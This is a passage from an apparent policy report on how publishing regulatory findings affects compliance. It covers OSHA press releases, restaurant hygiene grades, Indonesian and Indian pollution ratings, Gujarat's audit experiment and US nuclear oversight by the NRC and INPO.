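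Between five and 50 kilometers from the publicized workplace, the effect was about twice as large where the main newspaper had a small circulation. Small papers were more likely to print the story, which in the deterrence model raised q, the chance that the people who matter take notice. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, the journal's publisher, cautions that the decline of unions and local news could make press releases less effective.

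### Fading and other open questions

Johnson could observe the effect of a single release for three years, and it was about as large in the third year as in the first six months.

The whole policy might lose its effect as employers get used to it, but the evidence for this is weak. An early draft of *Does Publicizing Enforcement Deter Future Crime?* (Johnson 2013) reported no detectable effect in regions that had issued releases for years, which it identified as New England and the South Central states. Later versions replaced the South Central states with the Southeast and did find an effect in the early regions before 2009. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that he doubted the releases had a long-term effect. His doubt is worth taking seriously because Ernest Gellhorn observed that constant recall notices about cars had stopped being news, and OSHA went on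 to issue far more releases than in the years Johnson studied.

The design also leaves several practical questions unanswered:

- It measures publicity for penalties of around $40,000. A release about a $5,000 penalty or a $5 million one might work differently.
- It says little about the employer named in the release. Johnson found fewer violations at later inspections of those workplaces, but the result was no longer statistically significant when he left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.
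- It cannot show whether the releases were fair. Foulke complained that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small penalty escaped publicity altogether.
- It cannot show what happens when an agency stops. Johnson was willing to guess that injuries might rise, but he had not studied it.

### Mine safety records in company financial reports

The press releases mostly drew attention to OSHA inspection results that were already in a public database. A law about mines provides a cleaner test of whether attention alone changes behavior.

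In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly those with publicly traded shares, had to include the safety records of their US mines, such as serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths. They also had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector ordered miners out of a mine because of imminent danger. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published this information on its website.

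*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared mines owned by companies that report to the SEC with other mines, before and after a law required those companies to include their mines' safety records in financial reports. Inspectors visited both groups of mines, and both had their records online. Relative to the other mines, citations at the mines covered by the law fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners accepted slower work in exchange for safety. Share prices and mutual fund holdings indicated that investors had become more aware of safety problems.

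The main weakness is that the two groups of mines might have diverged anyway. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so other listed companies may have had other reasons to improve after the disaster. Still, these percentages are much smaller and more believable than Johnson's, and they suggest that a finding on an obscure website has less effect than the same finding in a document that investors read.

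### How the releases stopped

Many employers hated the releases. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends companies against OSHA, said that "one hundred percent of them were intended to embarrass" (*OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*, in the construction magazine ENR, spring 2017). Another defense lawyer complained that the releases often got facts wrong. That complaint has some merit, because OSHA announced penalties when it proposed them, before employers could contest them.

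After President Trump took office on January 20, 2017, OSHA issued no releases for about a month. It then publicized workshops and industry partnerships but no safety penalties. Conn told ENR that, based on his conversations with the incoming officials, he believed they had paused such releases until new appointees arrived. *Press Releases Reduce Workplace Injuries. So Why Has OSHA Stopped Issuing Them?* (Barab, 2017) reports that the agency had issued nine releases about enforcement by early August. Jordan Barab had been OSHA's deputy head under Michaels and strongly supported the policy. Johnson later said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming* that releases had dropped from a few dozen a month to four or five.

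Under President Biden, OSHA again regularly publicized large penalties. For example, it issued many press releases about blocked exits and other hazards at Dollar General, a discount chain.

The releases stopped again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February, OSHA cited Tesla over the electrocution of a worker at its factory in Austin, Texas, but did not announce the citation. Barab (2025) noted in *Dispatches From the Front Lines of Workplace Safety & Health* that the news came out because the Labor Department confirmed the citation to Reuters. OSHA's own list, *News Releases*, has none about an employer's safety violations in February or March 2025. The releases resumed in April, at a far lower rate than under Michaels.

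| Period | Enforcement releases per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2009 | 13 | Pacific Standard magazine, quoted by Barab |
| First half of 2016 | 44 | Pacific Standard magazine, quoted by Barab |
| January 20 to early August 2017 | About 1.4 | Barab |
| February and March 2025 | 0 | Count from OSHA's list |
| April 2025 to August 2026 | About 3 | Count from OSHA's list |

The last two rows cover safety citations and settlements. Adding whistleblower retaliation cases would raise the latest figure only to about 3.5. OSHA still publicizes some large penalties. In December 2025, it announced a proposed penalty of $1.2 million against a Connecticut earthwork contractor for continued violations.

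OSHA has also had less to publicize. In the first nine months of Trump's second term, it brought 35% fewer cases than in the same period of previous administrations, according to an analysis by Good Jobs First, a policy research group (Insurance Journal, 2026). Its penalties totaled $94 million, 47% lower than in the first nine months of the last 17 years. Employers who break a rule are therefore less likely to face a case, and fewer of those who do will be in the news.

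### The rule on injury records

OSHA's 2016 rule on injury records was harder to undo than its practice of issuing press releases. The rule required workplaces with at least 250 employees to submit detailed injury logs every year, and smaller ones in hazardous industries to submit an annual summary. OSHA planned to publish the data online with the employers' names. The data came from companies rather than inspectors, but publishing it had a similar purpose. Business groups sued, arguing among other things that Congress had not authorized OSHA to publish the records.

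Because the reporting requirement was a formal regulation, the Trump administration had to propose a change, take public comments and give reasons. In January 2019, two years after taking office, it dropped the requirement to submit detailed logs, citing workers' privacy, but still required the summaries. OSHA also tried to keep the summaries confidential, but federal courts ruled against it in 2020 and it began posting them. In 2023 the Biden administration restored the requirement for detailed logs, this time for workplaces with at least 100 employees in the most hazardous industries.

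OSHA was still releasing data collected under that rule a few months into Trump's second term, when it announced the release of the 2024 injury records in April 2025. Its list of announcements through August 2026 has no similar one for the 2025 records, but the agency could have posted them without an announcement.

No law required OSHA to issue the 2009 press releases, and the agency had never publicly announced its cutoff for issuing them, so officials could stop them without a hearing, a vote or an explanation. By contrast, Congress would have to repeal a law to end the disclosure of mine safety records in financial reports.

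## Public grades for restaurants and polluting factories

OSHA's press releases described specific hazards at individual workplaces. Many other regulators summarize an inspection as a letter, a star rating or a color that people can understand at a glance. Restaurants and factories are simpler to inspect than reactors or AI developers, and there are many more of them, so researchers have been able to measure how grades affect businesses and inspectors.

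### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their inspection results in the window, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. After each inspection the restaurant received a card with an A (90 to 100 points), a B (80 to 89) or a C (70 to 79). If the score was below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. Inspectors started from 100 and deducted fixed amounts, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches.

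The county had inspected restaurants for many years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) covers every inspection from 1996 to 1998, along with restaurants' revenue from tax records and data on hospital admissions.

Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over those three years, but much of the rise came from changes in scoring. In July 1997, before anyone had proposed the cards, the county dropped a subjective overall mark that could cost a restaurant 40 points. That change raised scores by about eight points. After allowing for it and for a smaller change in March 1998, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants could choose whether to show their cards. Their scores rose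 by 3.25 points, perhaps because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

Customers paid attention to the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its inspection score did. Under the compulsory rule, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B. This fits Ernest Gellhorn's finding that bad publicity is especially damaging to food sellers.

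The effect of publishing scores also depends on how they are presented. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

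### The dispute over food poisoning

In their most influential finding, Jin and Leslie used a statistical model to estimate that compulsory grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness by 20%. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's health finding in 61% of the debates about grading they identified.

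Ho and colleagues had initially believed the finding, but they began to doubt it while designing a trial of restaurant grades for King County, which includes Seattle. They realized that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then extended the California data back to 1983 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with salmonella testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region for several years.

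Los Angeles introduced its cards during this recovery. Neighboring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles. Northern California had no outbreak to recover from, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, they found an apparent effect of about the same size.

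They also found a flaw in the model. Jin and Leslie wanted to remove two influences: anything that changed food poisoning throughout California, and anything that changed digestive illness in general in Los Angeles. The standard calculation is

effect = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere)

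The original model left out a term, which forced both kinds of admission to follow the same trend outside Los Angeles, although they were moving in opposite directions. The table shows the problem with the rest of Southern California as the comparison. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions after 1998, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| Type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California, actual | Rest of Southern California, as the original model fitted it |
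|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

With the fitted trends, Los Angeles seems to have done much better than its neighbors on food poisoning and much worse on everything else. The model adds the two gaps, which gives an effect of −0.28, a fall of about 24%. With the actual trends, the effect is 0.02, which is close to zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still holds when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it is not statistically significant when the comparison is with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt this. Southern California is huge,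 and the decline had begun years before the cards. The model also shows an equally large effect in the other counties in the first quarter of 1998, when most restaurants in Los Angeles had not yet received a card.

The critics have the stronger case, but they have not shown that grades do nothing for health. Their own estimate from the corrected model is compatible with a reduction of up to about 18%. The trial in King County, which introduced grades in different areas in random order, provides better evidence. Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias reported in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020) that grading had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or food handling, though the trial could have missed a small benefit. Nobody in this debate re-examined the original findings on scores and revenue, so the cards probably did change where people ate.

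### Scores of exactly 90

Even if the revenue findings are right, higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. The distribution of scores in Los Angeles was smooth before the cards were introduced, but afterwards it had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

Some restaurants may have worked out what they needed for an A and stopped there. Jin and Leslie thought it far more plausible that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They compared this to a professor who bumps up a student who has barely missed an A. They had no evidence that bribery was a likelier explanation than sympathy, and the county made random follow-up inspections to deter it. The economist Matthew Makofske took up the less innocent possibility in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), which is about the same county's inspections.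 He called a 2025 paper on inspectors' behavior *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*

A cutoff creates a temptation to manipulate results that fall near it. In Los Angeles, moving from 89 to 90 was worth about $13,000 a year to an average restaurant, and the next ten points were worth nothing. OSHA's press releases avoided this problem because employers did not know the cutoff for issuing one. A grading scheme can't use secret cutoffs, because customers need to know what an A means.

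### Grade inflation in San Diego and noise in New York

Leniency at the cutoff can lead to grade inflation, where published grades rise without a matching improvement in compliance. Daniel Ho, who later led the re-examination of the Los Angeles study, analyzed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). In San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, nearly every restaurant had an A. Customers therefore learned almost nothing from the grade, and restaurants with mediocre hygiene had little reason to improve.

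New York City introduced letter grades in July 2010. Its grades did vary, but a good score at one inspection was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at the next, partly because inspectors scored so differently. Restaurants that missed an A got a second inspection before they had to post a grade, and could then contest the result. Ho found that these extra steps shifted inspectors' time away from more serious hazards and towards settling grades.

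These unreliable grades still had serious consequences. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues found in *What a Difference a Grade Makes* that New York restaurants with an A had higher revenue and were less likely to close than those with a B, while those with a C had lower revenue and were more likely to close. Some owners therefore gained or lost a good deal of money through luck.

The simple deterrence model assumed that a company that complies is never punished. Random grading breaks that assumption. Let p₁ be the chance of a bad grade for a business that violates the rule, and p₂ the chance for one that complies. The business now complies if

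C < (p₁ − p₂)(F + qR)

In the earlier invented example, a company spent $10 million on complying because violating had an expected cost of 0.5 × $26 million = $13 million. If a company that complies also has a 0.3 chance of a bad finding, complying reduces its expected losses by only 0.2 × $26 million = $5.2 million, which is less than the $10 million it would spend. Grade inflation lowers the chance that a violator gets a bad finding (p₁), while inconsistent inspection raises the chance that a complying company gets one (p₂). Either can remove the financial incentive to comply, regardless of how many people read the grades.

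There are partial remedies. Ho recommended releasing detailed inspection data so that outsiders could check how well the grading worked and explain the results to consumers. King County based its grades on several inspections instead of one, which reduces the influence of a single lenient or strict inspector. It also graded restaurants relative to others nearby, so they can't all get the top grade, but a restaurant's grade then depends partly on its neighbors.

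### How inspectors respond to publicity

Inspectors whose findings are published may face angrier owners, and might respond by becoming stricter or softer. In *Does Disclosure of Performance Information Influence Street-level Bureaucrats’ Enforcement Style?*, De Boer, Eshuis and Klijn (2018) surveyed 507 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority. They distinguished three enforcement styles: legal (sticking to the rules and imposing sanctions), facilitating (helping businesses comply), and accommodating (taking account of other people's views).

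Inspectors who perceived more disclosure reported more facilitation, more accommodation and a more legal style, though the association was weakest for the legal style. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these inspectors also perceived less resistance from businesses.

The survey is weaker evidence than the spike at 90, because it relied on inspectors' descriptions of their own behavior and did not measure whether their findings were correct. More help for businesses could improve compliance, or it could be the first step towards grades like San Diego's. The survey does suggest that publication changes how inspectors work, so a regulator that starts publishing grades cannot assume that grades from before and after the change measure the same thing.

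### Indonesia's five colors

In the early 1990s Indonesia had limits on industrial pollution but could rarely enforce them. Its environmental agency, BAPEDAL, had few inspectors, and the courts were weak and often corrupt. In 1995, with help from the World Bank, the agency set up a public rating scheme, the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER), which at first rated 187 factories on water pollution.

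PROPER used five colors. (The US nuclear regulator also uses colors for reactors.) The World Bank's *Greening Industry* (2000) tells the story of the first year, in which the ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | June 1995 | December 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | World-class performance | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Clearly better than the law requires | 5 | 4 |
| Blue | Meets the legal standard | 61 | 72 |
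| Red | Some effort, but below the standard | 115 | 108 |
| Black | No real effort, serious damage | 6 | 3 |

BAPEDAL knew that one mistake could discredit the program, so it checked the factories' own monitoring data against inspections, and an advisory committee reviewed the ratings before the minister approved them. In June 1995 the government publicly congratulated the five factories rated green. It told the others their ratings privately and gave those rated red or black until December to improve before it started naming them.

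The share of factories that met the standard rose from 35% to 41% during those six months, and to about half by the end of 1996. The period of private notice answered much of the objection that publicity punishes before proof, since a factory could correct an error or clean up before its name was published. Factories also faced the threat of publicity before the publicity itself, as tax debtors did with the Slovenian list. But people living downstream of a factory rated black had to wait six months to learn its rating.

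The black rating gave factories far below the standard a reason to make modest improvements, because they could move up to red. Under a simple pass or fail, they would have gained nothing from these. But PROPER had only a few broad categories, so most factories were still some distance from the next cutoff.

Later studies support the view that PROPER reduced pollution. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah estimated in *Public disclosure of industrial pollution* (2007) that it cut the two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32%. The response was fast, and strongest among factories with poor records. In a second paper (2009), they found that foreign-owned firms were more likely to respond than domestic private ones, perhaps because the foreign-owned firms had more to lose abroad. Afsah had helped develop the program, and BAPEDAL did not choose the factories at random,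 so the 32% estimate deserves some caution.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from public pressure. Allen Blackman, Afsah and Damayanti Ratunanda surveyed factory managers for *How do public disclosure pollution control programs work?* (2004). They concluded that an important reason for the improvement was that PROPER taught managers about their own factories' emissions and ways to reduce them. A confidential report might have had some of the same effect.

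PROPER stopped in 1998, amid the Asian financial crisis and the fall of President Suharto. Nabiel Makarim, who had led the program at BAPEDAL, revived it in 2002 after he became environment minister. It later expanded to cover air pollution and hazardous waste, and grew to include thousands of companies. Like OSHA's press releases, the original program depended heavily on officials who wanted it, and it was lucky that one of them later became minister.

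### Star ratings in Maharashtra

An Indian trial was designed to separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of telling managers about their own emissions. On June 5, 2017, the state of Maharashtra began publishing ratings of large factories, from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest. EPIC India, the Indian branch of a University of Chicago energy institute, helped design the scheme, which covered industries such as cement, chemicals and textiles. Just under 1,000 factories were large enough to qualify.

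The ratings used government measurements of particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. A factory's rating depended on the median of at least four recent samples from its chimneys, according to the Times of India's *Power plants get 5-star rating in state pollution study* (2018). Factories above the legal limit got one to three stars, and those within it got four or five.

When Maharashtra added 103 factories to the scheme, 36 got one star, 29 got two and 13 got three, according to EPIC India. Factories with three stars or fewer are over the limit, so about three-quarters of those added exceeded it. Maharashtra did not have San Diego's problem of giving almost everyone the top grade. But someone who sees three stars out of five could easily assume that the factory is average and obeys the law. The label "over the limit" would have prevented that mistake.

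*Clearing the air*, from the International Growth Centre, a research network, describes how researchers planned to choose at random which factories would have their ratings published and which would receive them privately. Equal improvement in both groups would probably mean that information alone had led factories to clean up, while improvement only among the publicly rated factories would probably mean that public pressure had. The researchers also wanted to know whether publication would lead the regulator to act more often or to leave enforcement to the public.

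The trial's results are still forthcoming, according to *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The sample is 700 factories, about half of them publicly rated. The states of Odisha and Jharkhand introduced ratings without waiting for the results. Odisha started rating 136 heavily polluting factories in 2018 and Jharkhand followed in 2019, according to Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) in *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency*. They present the launch itself as a major change in how India treats pollution data, which may be true, but they do not estimate whether the ratings made the air cleaner.

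### False audit reports in Gujarat

Several of the same economists had already studied false emissions measurements in Gujarat, another industrial state. Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

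The regulator trusted these audits so little that it hesitated to base strong penalties on them. Factory owners lost a court case in which they sought to abolish the system, arguing that the regulator was not using the reports.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described their experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed the auditor's position in four ways:

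- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of negotiating with the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles clustered at 90. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

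The factories with more honest auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, and the whole reduction came from the worst polluters, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The audit reports went to the regulator without being published. The regulator could close a factory for extreme violations, and managers apparently took that threat more seriously once the auditor was likely to report the truth.

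If Gujarat had instead published the old audits, residents would have read that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter, when only 41% did. Publication would have given polluting factories official evidence of compliance to show their critics, and punished the few factories whose auditors were honest. A published grade is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and publication can make the audit less reliable, because a favorable report becomes more valuable to the company paying for it.

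The experiment introduced the first three changes together, so it did not measure their separate effects. Random assignment would probably achieve little if factories could still bargain over the fee, and a fixed fee would not stop a lazy auditor from inventing numbers unless someone might repeat the measurements. Gujarat's regulator adopted all three changes in new guidelines in January 2015.

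## Nuclear plants: public findings from the regulator and secret ratings from the industry

Two organizations inspect nuclear power plants in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, publishes most of what its inspectors find. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies founded and fund, rates the same plants and shares the ratings only with the industry. INPO's defenders argue that secrecy makes inspections more honest because plant workers speak freely when their comments won't be made public.

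### How a problem gets a color

In 2000 the NRC replaced its old plant grades with the Reactor Oversight Process. Many people had considered the old grades inconsistent, subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a proposal from the agency's top staff official. *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group often critical of the NRC, describes a four-day workshop in 1998 where hundreds of inspectors, company representatives, state officials and campaigners discussed a replacement.

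At least two NRC inspectors work full time at every plant, much as resident examiners do at large banks. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. Each quarter, companies also report performance indicators, such as the number of sudden reactor shutdowns (scrams).

When an inspector notices a problem, the NRC asks a series of questions, which the law firm briefing Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) sets out in detail:

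1. Did the company fail to meet a requirement or standard, and could it reasonably have foreseen and corrected the problem?
2. Is the problem more than minor? If not, the company must still fix it, but the NRC does not treat it as a finding.
3. How much did the problem add to the risk of an accident? The answer determines the color.
4. If the color may be worse than Green, does the company dispute it? The company can reply in writing or at a conference before the NRC decides.

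The last step gives companies the notice and right to reply that Ernest Gellhorn wanted for all agency publicity.

For reactor equipment, the color depends mainly on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Color | Significance for safety | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
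| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A finding's color also depends on how long the problem lasted. Suppose a faulty pump raises the chance of core damage by 2 in 100,000 per year. If the fault lasts three months, the added risk is 0.25 × 2/100,000, or 5 in a million, which is White. If the company repairs the pump after a week, the added risk is about 0.4 in a million, which is Green. The NRC uses fixed criteria instead in areas such as emergency planning and security, where this calculation makes little sense.

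The NRC then uses the colors of findings and indicators to place each reactor in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. A reactor with only Green results is in Column 1 and receives the standard inspections. A White result usually moves it to Column 2 and brings an extra inspection. A Yellow finding, or until 2026 several Whites, leads to Column 3 and a broader inspection. A Red finding or repeated serious problems lead to Column 4, and a company may not run a reactor in Column 5. Companies pay the NRC by the hour for inspections, so moving to a worse column raises a company's bill as well as hurting its reputation.

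The NRC posts the indicators, inspection reports and column assignments on its website. For 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top category, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

### A pump at V.C. Summer

In 2025 workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina tested a pump that sends water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. A steam turbine drives the pump, so it can keep cooling the reactor if the plant loses electric power. In the test, the turbine spun too fast and shut itself off. Inspectors found that a linkage on the valve controlling the steam had stuck, and that the plant had done no preventive maintenance on it since 2017.

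The NRC rated the finding White and upheld that rating in its final decision, according to NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, a news report reposted on an industry forum. The plant moved to Column 2, which meant inspectors had to return to check that the owner, Dominion Energy, had understood and corrected the cause. The pump had failed during a test, not an emergency.

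White findings can also be signs of a wider decline. Remarks printed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) called the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts a "textbook example" of this. Pilgrim had entered Column 3 because of White indicators for shutdowns, and another White finding, about its relief valves, put it in Column 4 in 2015. Weeks later its owner, Entergy, announced that it would close the plant, citing low power prices and rising costs.

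### What the NRC withholds about security

The NRC originally published its security findings with its other findings. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it reconsidered what information might help someone planning to attack a plant, and in 2004 it stopped publishing the security findings. The public can now see only the cover letter of a security inspection report, according to the NRC's brochure *Reactor Oversight Process*.

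Secrecy about an unrepaired gap in a fence is easy to justify. It is harder to justify for a weakness that the company fixed years ago, though an old report might still reveal how the guards operate.

The NRC does publish yearly totals. It reported that its inspectors made 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024, and that none was worse than Green. But a lapse in government funding had interrupted inspections that year, and the agency had also changed its approach to them, so the totals alone don't show how much of the fall reflects better security.

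Independent inspection matters more when outsiders can't read the findings, but the NRC is giving some of it up. The agency has long run mock attacks to test the guards at each plant. In April 2026 it decided to phase these out by 2028 and let companies lead the drills while its inspectors observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

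### The industry's secret ratings

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many team members are experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and writes a confidential report, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

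*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives the grades of all their plants, with the companies named. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Rees's title refers to the companies' shared interest. After Three Mile Island, they understood that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a reason to put pressure on the worst performers. Peers were also hard to fool because they ran similar plants. In Rees's account, secrecy let workers admit problems without worrying about reporters, lawyers or the NRC, and it let chief executives criticize one another without harming the industry.

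Very few people see INPO's grades, but the chance that the people who matter take notice (q in the deterrence model) is close to 1, because they all understand the grades and have a stake in them. An insurer, for example, can raise a premium without first persuading the public.

Rees's own account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticized the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the backing of a regulator with legal powers.

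### The Critical Mass ruling and the critics

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had written about safety incidents at plants. INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them. The US Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold confidential commercial information, and the dispute was over what counted as confidential.

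Under an earlier test, the government could withhold a company's information only by showing that disclosure would probably make such information harder to obtain or cause substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington relaxed this test for information provided voluntarily, letting the government withhold it if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO never released its reports, so they stayed secret. The case concerned incident reports, but the same reasoning would protect plant ratings that INPO shared voluntarily.

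Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented, objecting that the new test gave too much weight to a company's habits of secrecy. An agency that could demand information might instead accept it as a voluntary submission, and so keep it from the public. The majority replied that the Act did not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible.

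Public Citizen later obtained some of INPO's plant evaluations through leaks and reported that they described many problems missing from the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. This supports both sides. INPO's teams apparently learned things that the public inspections missed or left out, as Rees would expect, but people living near those plants had no way of knowing about the problems.

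The need for candor is a better argument for keeping interviews secret than for keeping grades secret. A worker who admits a mistake needs protection, but a published grade need not identify the worker. Reports could also be published but barred from use in suits for damages, as Congress did with railroad accident reports in 1910. Publishing grades might still make chief executives more defensive towards INPO, and nobody has tested how much candor would be lost.

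### The hole at Davis-Besse

Neither system prevented one of the most dangerous failures at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

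In 2000 the plant's staff had photographed rust-colored deposits running down from the head, but a resident inspector who received a report containing the photograph did not recognize what it meant. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring, and gave the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced that decision.

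The plant's public record was good until the workers found the hole. Publishing findings could not help, because the inspectors had missed the corrosion. INPO's teams had also visited the plant, but their evaluations are secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the teams missed the corrosion or the company ignored a warning.

The difference between the two systems became clearer afterwards. The NRC issued a Red finding, kept the plant closed for about two years and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The inspector general and Congress's auditors published reports on the NRC's mistakes. INPO shared the technical lessons with its members, but the public could not examine INPO's performance in the same way.

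### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with an executive order directing the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In July the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, published its own requests in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). It argued that inspections had grown beyond what safety required and that long reports made the information people wanted hard to find.

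The NRC adopted much of what the industry wanted, though not all of it.

| Industry request | NRC decision in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abolish White findings | Kept them, but those that a company identifies itself no longer count in the Action Matrix, and several Whites no longer add up to Column 3 |
| Stop treating a problem as more than minor because of what it might have led to | Largely adopted |
| End or streamline reporting of Green and minor issues | Raised the threshold for Green findings but did not abolish them |
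| Let companies run the mock attacks | Adopted, with a phase-in by 2028 |

The commissioners approved the changes to White findings in January (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Pilgrim reached Column 3 through White results, so a similar plant would probably stay in Column 2 longer under the new rule.

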